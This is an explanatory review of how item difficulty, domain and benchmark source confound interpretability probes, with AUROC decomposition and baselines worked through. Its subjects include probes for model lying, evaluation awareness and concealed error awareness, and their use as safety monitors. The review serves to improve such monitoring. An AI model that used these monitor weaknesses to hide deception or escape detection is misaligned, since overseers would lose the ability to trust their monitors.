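# Separating Item Difficulty from the Phenomenon Studied in Interpretability Datasets

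## What gets confused in an interpretability dataset

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. When a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. Researchers compare activations across texts to find signs of things that the output may not reveal, such as whether the model is lying or whether it detects that it is being tested. If the texts with lies in them are also harder, a difference in activations may come from the difficulty rather than the lying.

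In most of these searches, a researcher collects items that show the phenomenon and items that do not, runs the model on all of them, records the activations, and looks for differences between the two sets. An item is a single question, prompt or task, and the respondent, a term from test theory, is whatever answers it. The respondent is usually a language model, but it can also be a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) or one model under a particular instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes a deception dataset that varies the instruction. Each factual statement appears twice, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one.

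A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict the label, such as "lie" or "no lie", from a model's activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a probe is often just a logistic regression. A feature is a direction in the activations that researchers take to represent a concept. Many features come from sparse autoencoders, which are smaller networks that learn to rebuild the model's activations from a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit is a candidate feature, and it "fires" on a text when its value rises above zero. Barez and colleagues hold that firing is not enough to show that a feature represents a concept, and that changing the feature should also change what the model does.

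Some probes are later used as monitors, which *Telling FIBS* (2026) defines as any trusted systems that flag specific behaviours in another, usually more powerful, model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this shift from diagnostic tools that showed what information a layer holds to active safety monitors. A research probe that tracks the wrong thing undermines a paper's conclusions. The same fault does more harm in a monitor, which then misses the behaviour or flags innocent text.

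Researchers usually evaluate a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen item with the phenomenon higher than a randomly chosen item without it, counting ties as half. Chance performance is 0.5, and a perfect ranking is 1.

Comparing text that contains reasoning with text that doesn't may select features that respond to words common in reasoning rather than to reasoning itself. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) followed earlier work in making this comparison to find "reasoning features". They recorded each feature's highest activation in each text and kept the 100 features whose average highest activation differed most between the two sets, measured in standard deviations. Then they inserted a few of the words that most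 strongly activated each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features activated on the altered text. Written-out reasoning contains more words like "wait" and "but" than direct answers do, so the comparison could not show whether a feature responded to the reasoning or to those words.

The extra "wait"s are a confounder, meaning an attribute that is distinct from the phenomenon, is unevenly distributed between the two sets, and has its own effect on the activations. A high AUROC does not rule out a confounder. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026), which uses the term "nuisance", gives a short argument for this that restaurant reviews can illustrate. Suppose one score is 1 if a review praises the service and 0 if it does not, and a second score adds half a point to the first if the review praises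 the food. The second score is at least 1 for every review that praises the service and at most 0.5 for every other review. Both scores therefore separate the two groups perfectly and have an AUROC of 1, but only the second changes when praise for the food is added or removed.

Klein found the same thing in real probes. In the training reviews, opinions of food and service agreed nine times out of ten. Among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, reversing only the opinion of the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service in one model, and by 25% to 63% in another. The composition of the training sample mattered more than any natural tie between the attributes. In ordinary product reviews, whether writers mention themselves is unrelated to whether they liked the product. Probes still came to depend on it when the training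 sample linked the two, and most of that dependence disappeared when the sample did not. Klein did not test difficulty as a nuisance attribute, but the argument applies to any attribute that activations carry, including difficulty.

### Difficulty, domain and competence

Difficulty is how hard an item is on a scale that applies to everyone who attempts it. Domain is the item's subject or source, such as algebra, contract law, or a particular benchmark. Competence is how well the model under study does on the item. These three are often correlated with each other, and any of them can be correlated with the label.

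Difficulty is easy to find in activations. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained linear probes on 60 models to predict how hard competition mathematics problems had been for human contestants. The best probes' predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the difficulty measured from contestants' results. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a probe's predictions still correlate positively with difficulty after controls for the length and topic of the prompt. In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), a single measure of how many dimensions the activations spread over distinguished the easiest problems in a mathematics benchmark from the hardest with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96, depending on the size of the model. This separation does not simply reflect failure, since the largest model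 succeeded in 48% of its attempts at the hard problems.

Domain is a problem because researchers tend to take the two halves of a comparison from different sources. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) compares English questions, which its models answered correctly 62% of the time, with questions in Indian languages, which they answered correctly 48% of the time. The paper does not attribute the gap to language, because the two collections may also differ in subject matter, difficulty, answer options and translation. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied three types of reasoning, each drawn from a different benchmark. The model's accuracy ranged from 73.2% to 93.6% across the benchmarks, so reasoning type, source and accuracy all changed together. Sources also differ in layout, and Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness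 Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that a probe for evaluation awareness mostly tracked the layout of benchmark questions.

Difficulty and domain are properties of the item, while competence depends on both the item and the respondent. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) argue that difficulty, too, varies with whoever attempts the item, much as two pupils can struggle with different parts of the same exam.

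There is fairly strong evidence that models disagree about which items are difficult. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, the item-by-item correlation between two models' right and wrong answers lies between 0.40 and 0.52. The paper treats this as enough for a coarse measure of difficulty, which seems fair, but one model still gets many items right that another gets wrong. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gave 89 mathematics problems to two small open models and classified each problem by whether the model solved it almost at once, solved it only with a longer allowance of text, or never solved it. Only 42 of the 89 problems were in the same class for both models. The models also failed differently. On problems from the main batch that a model did not solve at once, one model's success rate rose from zero to 79% as the allowance grew eightfold, while the other's stayed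 at 10% to 12%.

Changing the wording of a question or a setting of the model can change how items rank by difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of the same school mathematics problems in several languages and found an average rank correlation of only 0.48 between pairs of languages, though noise in the estimates must have lowered that figure somewhat. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues ran one model at low, medium and high reasoning effort. As the effort rose, the correlation between the difficulty a probe predicted for the model and the difficulty students had experienced fell from about 0.65 to about 0.45. It is probably best for a dataset to treat one model at two effort settings as two respondents.

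Matching the two halves of a dataset on human ratings of difficulty does not match them on the studied model's competence. A dataset that is well matched for one model can also become unbalanced when another team reuses it on a different model.

Sometimes the label itself is close to a label of competence. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, looked for features that separate good reasoning from bad. They compared 1,000 attempts that had earned a high reward in training with 1,000 that had earned a low one, and some features did separate the two groups. But 99% of the high-reward attempts contained a boxed final answer, against 69% of the low-reward ones. A classifier using only the attempt's length, whether the reasoning had ended properly and whether there was a boxed answer reached an AUROC of 0.70. The researchers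 concluded that the features mostly marked finished solutions. A model presumably leaves more solutions unfinished on problems that are too hard for it, so the "bad reasoning" label may partly mark hard items, although the study did not measure this.

### A feature that responds only to difficulty

Suppose a feature fires on 70% of hard items and 20% of easy ones, whether or not the phenomenon is present. Suppose also that 80% of the items in the phenomenon set are hard, compared with 20% in the control set. With 100 items in each set, the feature fires on 60 items in the phenomenon set and 30 in the control set.

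| | Hard items | Easy items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon set | 56 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 60 of 100 |
| Control set | 14 of 20 | 16 of 80 | 30 of 100 |

The feature fires on 60% of items in the phenomenon set and 30% of items in the control set. The odds of firing are therefore 1.5 and about 0.43, which gives an odds ratio of 3.5. But in both sets the feature fires on 70% of hard items and 20% of easy items, so the odds ratio within each level of difficulty is exactly 1. The whole effect arises because the phenomenon set has a larger share of hard items.

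Collecting more data does not help. With 200 items in each set, the gap between 60% and 30% is already about six standard errors wide, and a larger sample only makes the false finding look more certain. A held-out test set with the same mix does not help either, because the feature will do just as well there.

A probe can do better than the single feature because it can combine everything in the activations that bears on difficulty. A probe that recovered difficulty perfectly, and nothing else, would reach an AUROC of 0.80 on these two sets. The baseline here should therefore be 0.80 rather than the usual 0.5. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model was trained on benchmark questions, sets a similar standard. When a difference between two sets of items defines the property, the control should include the strongest possible classifier built from the surface difference between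 the sets.

The same imbalance can also hide a real effect. Suppose a feature fires on 30% of hard control items and 70% of easy ones, and the phenomenon raises both rates by ten percentage points. In the two sets above, the feature would fire on 48% of the phenomenon items and 62% of the controls. A researcher who compared only these totals would wrongly conclude that the phenomenon makes the feature fire less often.

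The obvious fix in the example is to compare hard items with hard items and easy items with easy ones. This works because there are only two difficulty levels and each item's level is known. Real items either have no difficulty label or have one that describes difficulty for people or other models, not for the model being studied.

### Why look to educational testing

Probing researchers have studied difficulty before. In *Test Harder than You Train*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2021) trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones, to see whether the probes had found linguistic knowledge or only shallow cues. For grammatical relations between words, they trained on neighbouring words and tested on words more than four places apart, and accuracy never passed 46%. A gentler split brought it up to 62%, still well below the 85% that a probe trained on all the examples reached on hard cases.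 But "hard" described the labelling task the probe had to learn, not a question the language model had to answer, and they had to choose their own measures of difficulty, such as sentence length.

Educational testing has better-developed measurement methods. An exam mark depends on both the pupil's ability and the exam's difficulty, so test makers developed item response theory to separate the two. It uses a record of who answered which items correctly to estimate each respondent's ability and each item's difficulty on one scale. Test makers also developed differential item functioning (DIF) analysis to find items on which two groups perform differently even when their ability is equal. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), for example, uses it to check a new test for differences by gender and race. Both methods seem suited to interpretability datasets because they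 hold one source of variation fixed while examining another, which the comparison in the table needed to do.

Researchers have already applied parts of this procedure to language models. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) uses an item response model to separate a model's ability from the difficulty of its tasks when it compares languages. More response data is also becoming available. The repository behind *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) holds more than 10.7 million individual responses from 444 models, though the number of models that answered each dataset varies between 11 and 252. No published study appears to have applied the whole procedure to an interpretability dataset. A close precedent is *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which trained probes to predict, from a model's activations, the difficulty that an item response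 model had assigned to each planning problem. Its tests held out one entire task at a time so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising the task.

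## How difficulty passes for knowledge of the outcome

Confounding by difficulty is hardest to avoid when the label is whether the model answered correctly. Models fail more often on hard items, so a probe that tracks difficulty will predict success to some degree even if it detects nothing about the particular attempt. Several studies have nonetheless taken high AUROCs as evidence that activations reveal how an attempt will end.

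Much of this work concerns reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split the working at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". They had another model mark the intermediate answer in each piece as right or wrong, then trained small probes to predict the mark from the activations at the end of the piece. Most of the probes scored above 0.7, and one passed 0.9 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Stopping the model once the probe gave a high probability that the answer was right shortened the text by up to 24% without reducing accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models encode whether they are right but fail to use the information.

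Other studies found a signal much earlier. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) had a model answer 1,500 mathematics problems once each and trained probes on its activations after the first few tokens (words or word fragments) to predict whether the answer would be correct. The AUROC was already 0.84 after four tokens, which David interpreted as an internal self-assessment of success. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reached 0.79 from the first step of the reasoning, while a classifier given only the words of that step reached 0.59. The paper took this gap to mean that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

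After four tokens, the model has written about as much as "Okay, so I". Its attempt can hardly have gone wrong by then, but it has already read the whole problem. In David's sample, the problem was also unusually informative about the outcome, because half the problems came from the two easiest levels of the benchmark, where the model succeeded 85.1% of the time, and half from the two hardest, where it succeeded 32.1% of the time. Those rates imply that a predictor using only which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77. The probe had more information than that, since it also scored 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones, but that information could still be about difficulty, which also varies within each half.

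Before a model has written a single token, probes can predict fairly well whether it will succeed. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from the end of the prompt. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the probes reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.85, depending on the model and its settings, while a classifier based on the words of the question reached 0.58 to 0.72. For one model, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high effort. Perhaps this is because more of the outcome depends on what happens during a long attempt, but the model also failed less often at high effort, which left fewer failures to train the probe on.

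### Splitting the AUROC into two parts

When a dataset holds several attempts at each item, some of the success-failure pairs behind an AUROC consist of two attempts at the same item and others of attempts at different items. Suppose there are W pairs of the same-item kind and B of the other, and that a score ranks w and b of them correctly, counting ties as half. The AUROC over all pairs is (w + b) / (W + B). The AUROC within items is w / W and the AUROC between items is b / B, so the overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

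pooled AUROC = λ × within-item AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-item AUROC

λ is W / (W + B), the share of success-failure pairs that come from the same item. Bulut uses this decomposition to show what can be concluded from a pooled AUROC. A score that depends only on the item is the same for every attempt at that item, so all its same-item pairs are ties and its within-item AUROC is exactly 0.5. A within-item AUROC above 0.5 therefore requires some information about the attempt. A high between-item AUROC can come from information about the item, the attempt or both.

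Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) independently arrived at the same decomposition in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* and illustrated the problem with two questions. A model attempts each question ten times, succeeding nine times on the easy one and once on the hard one. A score gives 1 to every attempt at the easy question and 0 to every attempt at the hard one. The ten successes and ten failures form 100 pairs of one success and one failure.

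| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Ranking by the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | Hard question | 81 | Correct |
| Hard question | Easy question | 1 | Wrong |
| Easy question | Easy question | 9 | Tie |
| Hard question | Hard question | 9 | Tie |

In 18 of the 100 pairs, both attempts are at the same question, so λ is 0.18. The score ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, a between-item AUROC of about 0.99. The pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99, or 0.90. The score cannot help in choosing among ten attempts at the same question, but someone who saw only the pooled figure might think it was good at detecting failures.

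Adding questions shrinks the within-item part of the pooled AUROC further. With 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, each attempted ten times, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs come from the same question, so λ falls to 0.0036. The score's pooled AUROC is still 0.90, and raising its within-item AUROC from 0.5 to a perfect 1 would add less than 0.002.

Zhou and colleagues measured a model's certainty about each token it writes by the gap in score between its most probable next token and the twentieth most probable. They averaged this gap over each answer, for five models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. On average, 99.05% of pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer came from different questions. The measure had an AUROC of 0.801 on those pairs and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. Its AUROC over all pairs was 0.799.

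With one attempt per item, no pair can come from the same item, so λ is zero and the pooled AUROC compares only different items. Even a high AUROC cannot show by itself that a probe has found anything about the attempt. David's study used one attempt per item. Its model also always chose the most probable next token, so further attempts under the same settings would have repeated the first.

Researchers can deal with this in two ways, and Bulut tried both. They can test whether the probe improves on a question-only baseline, a predictor that uses what is known about the item and nothing about the attempt. Or they can collect many attempts per item and evaluate the probe within each item.

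### Testing early signals against the problem itself

Bulut fixed the analysis for the baseline comparison before looking at the outcomes of the test problems. The attempts came from the same two small models and 89 mathematics problems. The baseline used the benchmark's difficulty rating, the topic, five simple counts from the problem's text and which model made the attempt. Bulut then added fifteen summary measures of the attempt's first 512 tokens, such as how uncertain the model's next-token predictions were and how far its activations moved from one token to the next.

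On 33 test attempts, the AUROC was 0.83 for the baseline and 0.85 with the early signals. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.054 to +0.167, so the result is compatible with no gain or a substantial one. The baseline already ranked all 16 of one model's attempts perfectly, so only the other model's 17 attempts could show any improvement. Removing the difficulty rating from the baseline should have weakened it but instead raised its AUROC to 0.91, which suggests that figures from 33 attempts are unstable. Fifteen summaries may also miss something that a probe on the full activations would find. This test is weak evidence on its own, and Bulut treats it only as supporting evidence.

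Bulut next tested how well difficulty alone could predict success in much larger public datasets. Bulut estimated each problem's difficulty from the share of *other* attempts at it that had succeeded, using neither the text of the question nor anything from the attempt being predicted. On 192,315 answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 mathematics problems, this estimate reached an AUROC of 0.873, even though 92% of the problems had only one other attempt. On 64 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with 256 attempts at each by Llama-3.3-70B, it reached 0.917. According to Bulut, published probes that predict reasoning outcomes have AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95.

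The pass rate of the other attempts probably understates how well difficulty can predict the outcome. For each successful attempt at the easy question in the example above, eight of the other nine attempts succeeded, while for the failed attempt all nine did. The predictor therefore ranks every same-item pair the wrong way round, and its pooled AUROC is 0.81 instead of 0.90. But a high AUROC for this predictor shows only that difficulty could account for the published results. The probes behind those results came from other models and datasets, and none had access to the outcomes of other attempts.

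The most informative of Bulut's tests evaluates one probe in both ways. It uses a public dataset in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, attempts each of 128 mathematics problems 256 times. Bulut ran the recorded text back through a copy of the model to get its activations, and trained a probe closely modelled on David's. After four tokens, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.849 (interval 0.735 to 0.919), which matches David's 0.84.

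Bulut then scored the same probe within each of the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures. These problems account for 5,632 attempts and 94% of failures in the dataset. The average within-problem AUROC was 0.496, with an interval from 0.466 to 0.527. Weighting the problems by their number of success-failure pairs gave 0.515, also indistinguishable from chance. The probe did no better with more text at any of ten points between 4 and 512 tokens. For this model and these problems, nearly all of the pooled figure came from differences between problems.

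However, the reconstruction does not match all of David's results. Bulut's pooled AUROC dropped to 0.59 after 16 tokens and stayed near 0.55 from 32 tokens on, whereas David's remained around 0.8 past 100 tokens. Bulut suggests that the activations of the latest tokens carry information about the prompt that fades as the model writes. That would explain the drop but not why David saw none. The two studies used different models, and David had about twelve times as many problems. Bulut's result is a good reason to doubt that the early figure of 0.84 is evidence of self-assessment, but a weaker reason to doubt the later figures.

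Bulut's study has other limits. Its own two models are small, and all three models whose internal signals Bulut measured ran in 4-bit form, which stores each weight less precisely. The compressed copy's top prediction matched the recorded token about 91% of the time, so its activations may differ somewhat from those of the model that wrote the text. Only the pass-rate predictor extends beyond mathematics. Zhang and colleagues probed points where the model has just stated an intermediate answer. Bulut predicts that a question-only baseline and a within-problem evaluation would shrink their figures substantially, but does not test this.

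### Signals that remain within a problem

Differences between problems predict the label much better than differences between attempts at the same problem, so a probe trained on many problems at once may learn little about what separates a good attempt from a bad one. Bulut therefore subtracted each problem's average activations and trained a new probe on what remained, which contained only a little information about the attempt. The new probe was at chance after four tokens (0.490), reached 0.556 after 32 (interval 0.522 to 0.588), and scored between 0.52 and 0.54 at later points.

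Separate probes for each problem showed that most of the signal lay in three of the 22 problems, where a probe told successes from failures after four tokens with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.92. Bulut ran this check after seeing the main results, and with 22 problems a few might score well by luck. But when Bulut shuffled the labels a dozen times at each of four points, no problem scored above 0.76. The three problems contain only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed attempts were between a sixth and a quarter as long as the successful ones, apparently because the model sometimes answered without reasoning, which was visible from the start. In the third, the lengths were similar, so the attempts must have differed in some other way.

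*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) offers stronger evidence that an early signal can carry information about the attempt itself. The study used a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes each token through the same layers four times. The model had to decide whether a statement follows from a few facts and rules. A probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning, restricted to attempts that had not yet stated an answer, reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens.

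Kirin suspected that difficulty explained the probe's result and generated 1,164 further questions to check. This time the baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question, including prompt length and the number of reasoning steps needed. The baseline scored 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Combining them raised the score to 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, but the interval for that gain just includes zero. Question-level facts could therefore match the probe when Kirin pooled the questions.

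The probe still worked when Kirin compared attempts at the same question. In 73 pairs of one right and one wrong attempt, it scored the right one higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. The probe's success came almost entirely from pairs in which the model would commit to an answer sooner in the wrong attempt. It ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and 52% of the rest, which suggests that the signal was something like haste.

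A simple classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, so the signal was visible in the text and is not evidence of hidden self-knowledge. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems and 57% on a sibling model, neither distinguishable from chance. Early information about an attempt can exist, but so far the positive result covers only one task and one model.

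Yuan and colleagues compared their probe's scores on successful and failed attempts at the same problem, using complete attempts rather than the first step. They sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems, and between 13 and 24 problems per model had both successes and failures. In four models, failed attempts scored 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations higher on the error probe than successful ones. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to within-problem AUROCs of about 0.54 to 0.69. In a fifth model, trained specifically for reasoning, successful attempts scored higher, although only 14 problems were available.

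They also used the probe to choose among twelve attempts at each problem, picking the one with the lowest error score. This is a more practical test of the same thing, because the choice requires information that distinguishes attempts at the same problem. The chosen answer was right on 62% of problems for one model and 70% for another, compared with 56% and 72% for random choice and 75% for both models for taking the most common answer. The probe's headline AUROC of 0.95 on complete attempts would lead most readers to expect better choices.

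Information about the attempt seems to build up towards its end. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the model's certainty over the opening tokens barely distinguished right from wrong attempts at the same question, while its certainty over the tokens of the final answer had a within-question AUROC of 0.633. The gap between ranking questions and ranking attempts within a question also depends on which questions are in the sample, because questions that a model always or never answers correctly are easy to rank and produce no within-question pairs. When Zhou and colleagues dropped these questions, the measure's ability to rank questions by pass rate fell from 0.740 to 0.666, against 0.615 for ranking attempts within a question, and the interval for the remaining difference includes zero.

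A difficulty signal is still useful for decisions about questions, such as how many attempts each one should get. Zhou and colleagues made that decision using the certainty of the first 1,000 tokens. Compared with making 256 attempts at every question, this cut the text generated by 82% and lowered accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

### Hallucination detectors that read the question

A hallucination is an answer that sounds plausible but is false or unsupported by the material supplied. Many detectors use the model's activations to flag such answers, on the theory that the activations differ when the model lacks the relevant knowledge. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) tested how well a detector could perform without those activations. They passed each question through a separate text encoder with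 22.7 million parameters, too small to hold much factual knowledge, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. Across six datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83.

If a model is good at science and bad at history, a detector can predict the model's errors well by recognising history questions. It can also use the form of the question, because a model that guesses will get about half of all two-option questions right and almost no open-ended ones. Flawed answer keys can help the detector too. One dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, although he also worked in others, so some correct answers count as hallucinations, and a detector can learn which kinds of question have this fault.

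Seo and colleagues then reduced the shortcuts by making sure that no domain appeared in both the training and test sets. On ParaRel, a dataset of simple facts, the question-only classifier's AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and that of a probe on LLaMA's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. The probe's lead over the question-only classifier therefore grew from 0.06 to 0.13. On a dataset of longer answers, the same change cut the lead from 0.15 to 0.07.

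They probably overstate the model's awareness of its own knowledge by attributing this whole lead to it. Part of the lead may still come from information about the question, because the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model presumably describe a question in more detail than a tiny encoder does.

*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows that the type of task alone can predict hallucinations almost as well as a leading detector. The comparison uses RAGTruth, a benchmark in which models answer questions, summarise texts or turn structured data into prose. LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the data-to-prose responses, 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries. A rule that predicts a hallucination for every data-to-prose response and no others has an AUROC of 0.712. ReDeEP,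 a detector that measures how the model draws on the supplied text and on its own stored knowledge, scored 0.733 in one version and 0.746 in another.

The same decomposition applies here, with tasks in place of items. ReDeEP scored 0.73 on the whole benchmark, but 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-prose, which is worse than chance. A linear probe could identify the data-to-prose task perfectly from the activations, so any detector trained on activations can learn to use the task as a shortcut. Linear probes trained to detect hallucinations still did better than chance within tasks, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69. But when the researchers tested the detectors on a different dataset, all scored between 0.48 and 0.55.

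The strength of these shortcuts varies by benchmark. *PARALLAX* (2026) reports that a text-only baseline scores 0.69 to 0.98 on benchmarks with pre-written answers and about 0.50 on those where the model generates its own. But some shortcuts can remain even when the model generates its own answers. Seo and colleagues' question-only classifier predicted LLaMA's errors in such answers well.

A stricter baseline replaces the small encoder with another language model of similar size. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or another model's activations on the same question. If the first model's activations held information about its own competence that the other model's lacked, the probe trained on them should predict better. On the full test sets, it had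 no consistent advantage.

This could have happened because the models mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. Any two of them agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so information about one model's success is also information about the other's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, the probe on the model's own activations did better, closing about 5% of the gap between the other probe's AUROC and a perfect score. On mathematics it still had no advantage. The factual result suggests that activations carry some information about what a particular model knows, beyond how difficult the question is for models in general. But the probes read the activations at the end of the question, before the model had begun to answer, so even this advantage reflects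 the model's competence on the question, not whether a particular attempt would succeed.

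## When the source or the instruction fixes the label

Comparing items of similar difficulty works only if the items with the phenomenon and the items without it both include hard and easy ones. Some datasets don't allow such a comparison. If every item with the phenomenon comes from one benchmark and every item without it comes from another, the source and the label are perfectly confounded, meaning each determines the other. An instruction can also be confounded with the label in this way if it determines which items count as lies.

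Statisticians call a question identified if enough data of the kind collected would settle it. With perfect confounding, whether a probe tracks the phenomenon or the source is not identified. More items from the same two benchmarks would not help, and neither would statistical adjustment.

### Three types of reasoning from three benchmarks

Sahoo and colleagues built such a dataset to show what is wrong with a common way of studying reasoning. They took 250 deductive items (applying rules to reach a conclusion that must follow) from the benchmark LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive items (generalising from examples) from ARC-Challenge, and 250 abductive items (choosing the best explanation) from αNLI. Each item's label depended only on which benchmark it came from. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey, reports that most benchmarks isolate a single type of reasoning, so other researchers have little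 choice but to label items the same way.

A linear probe on the 32nd of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers distinguished the three types with 100% accuracy. A probe trained to identify the benchmark also reached 100%, because the two probes had the same labels under different names. Sahoo and colleagues recommend always reporting the two accuracies side by side. That is good advice when the labels differ on some items, but here the two accuracies had to match.

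They then tried to remove the influence of format. They fitted a regression that predicted each item's activations from its benchmark, its number of answer options and the length of the model's response, subtracted the predictions, and trained new probes on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%. The paper concludes that format accounts for the entire separation and that no geometry specific to reasoning remains.

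That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose one number in the model's activations was 10 on every deductive item and 0 on every other item. All the deductive items come from LogiQA, so the regression would predict 10 for LogiQA and 0 for the other benchmarks, and the subtraction would leave 0 everywhere. The probe would fall to chance even though the model represented deduction perfectly.

The same thing happens with less tidy activations. A regression that includes an indicator for each benchmark leaves a remainder whose average is zero within each benchmark, and therefore within each reasoning type. A theorem in *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, covers this case. If every class has the same average activations, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. The loss used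 to train logistic regression is convex, so a probe on the remainder had nothing to learn. (Sahoo and colleagues used ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates, so slight differences between the averages may have survived.)

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that when both classes have the same average, nonlinear classifiers may still recover the label, and even a linear score can have an AUROC above chance. For example, suppose a score is 0 for every item in one class, while in the other class it is 1 for nine items out of ten and −9 for the tenth. Both averages are zero, but the AUROC is 0.9. A more flexible probe might therefore succeed after the averages are equalized, but this would not show that it had detected the phenomenon, since the signal could again come from the benchmark.

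Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the adjustment may have removed genuine signal, and they suggest that future work adjust only for option count and response length. That would remove less signal, but the result would be no more conclusive. αNLI is the only one of the three benchmarks with two options per question, so adjusting for option count would still remove the average difference between abductive items and the rest. The other two benchmarks, LogiQA and ARC, both have four options, and a probe separated them almost perfectly when the researchers dropped αNLI. But they also differ in subject, vocabulary and difficulty. LogiQA was the hardest of the three for the model and ARC the easiest, so a probe that tracked only difficulty would separate them to some extent.

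The paper reports a check in which a classifier given only the number of options scored 33.3%. This is puzzling, because it should have reached 66.7%. Every two-option item comes from αNLI, and guessing the same benchmark for every four-option item would be right half the time.

The paper makes a better argument in passing. ARC's questions probably involve a mixture of reasoning types, so some of the "inductive" labels must be wrong. A probe that tracked reasoning type would predict a different label for those items, but this probe predicted "inductive" for all of them. This is a fair reason to think that the probe relied on the source, but it isn't evidence that the model has no representation of reasoning type, because a probe can predict these labels from the source alone.

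### Evidence from the model's text and from steering

Two further experiments do not depend on the regression. In the first, Sahoo and colleagues wrote a short description of each type of reasoning and used the model's activations to match each of its written solutions to the closest description. The match agreed with the benchmark's label 42.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. They call this near random and infer that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks.

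If the figure covers all 750 solutions, it is more than five standard errors above chance. The paper planned to treat agreement significantly above chance as a sign that the model adapts its strategy, so by that test the result instead suggests adaptation. The evidence is still weak. For instance, solutions to ARC's science questions might resemble the description of induction because of their vocabulary. And if the model did reason differently on the three benchmarks, three hand-written descriptions might not capture the differences.

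The second experiment used steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model writes. The direction ran from the average activations for one reasoning type to the average for another. The researchers applied it to at most 15 items that the model had got wrong. With steering, the model answered 40.0% of them correctly, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives a p-value of 6/21, or 0.286.

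Steering is the right kind of evidence to look for, because a probe's results poorly predict what changing the activations will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores based on how features vary with behaviour do not generally determine the effect of an intervention. When they switched off single features in four model-autoencoder pairs, predictions from linear probes had the right sign in only 17% to 35% of cases.

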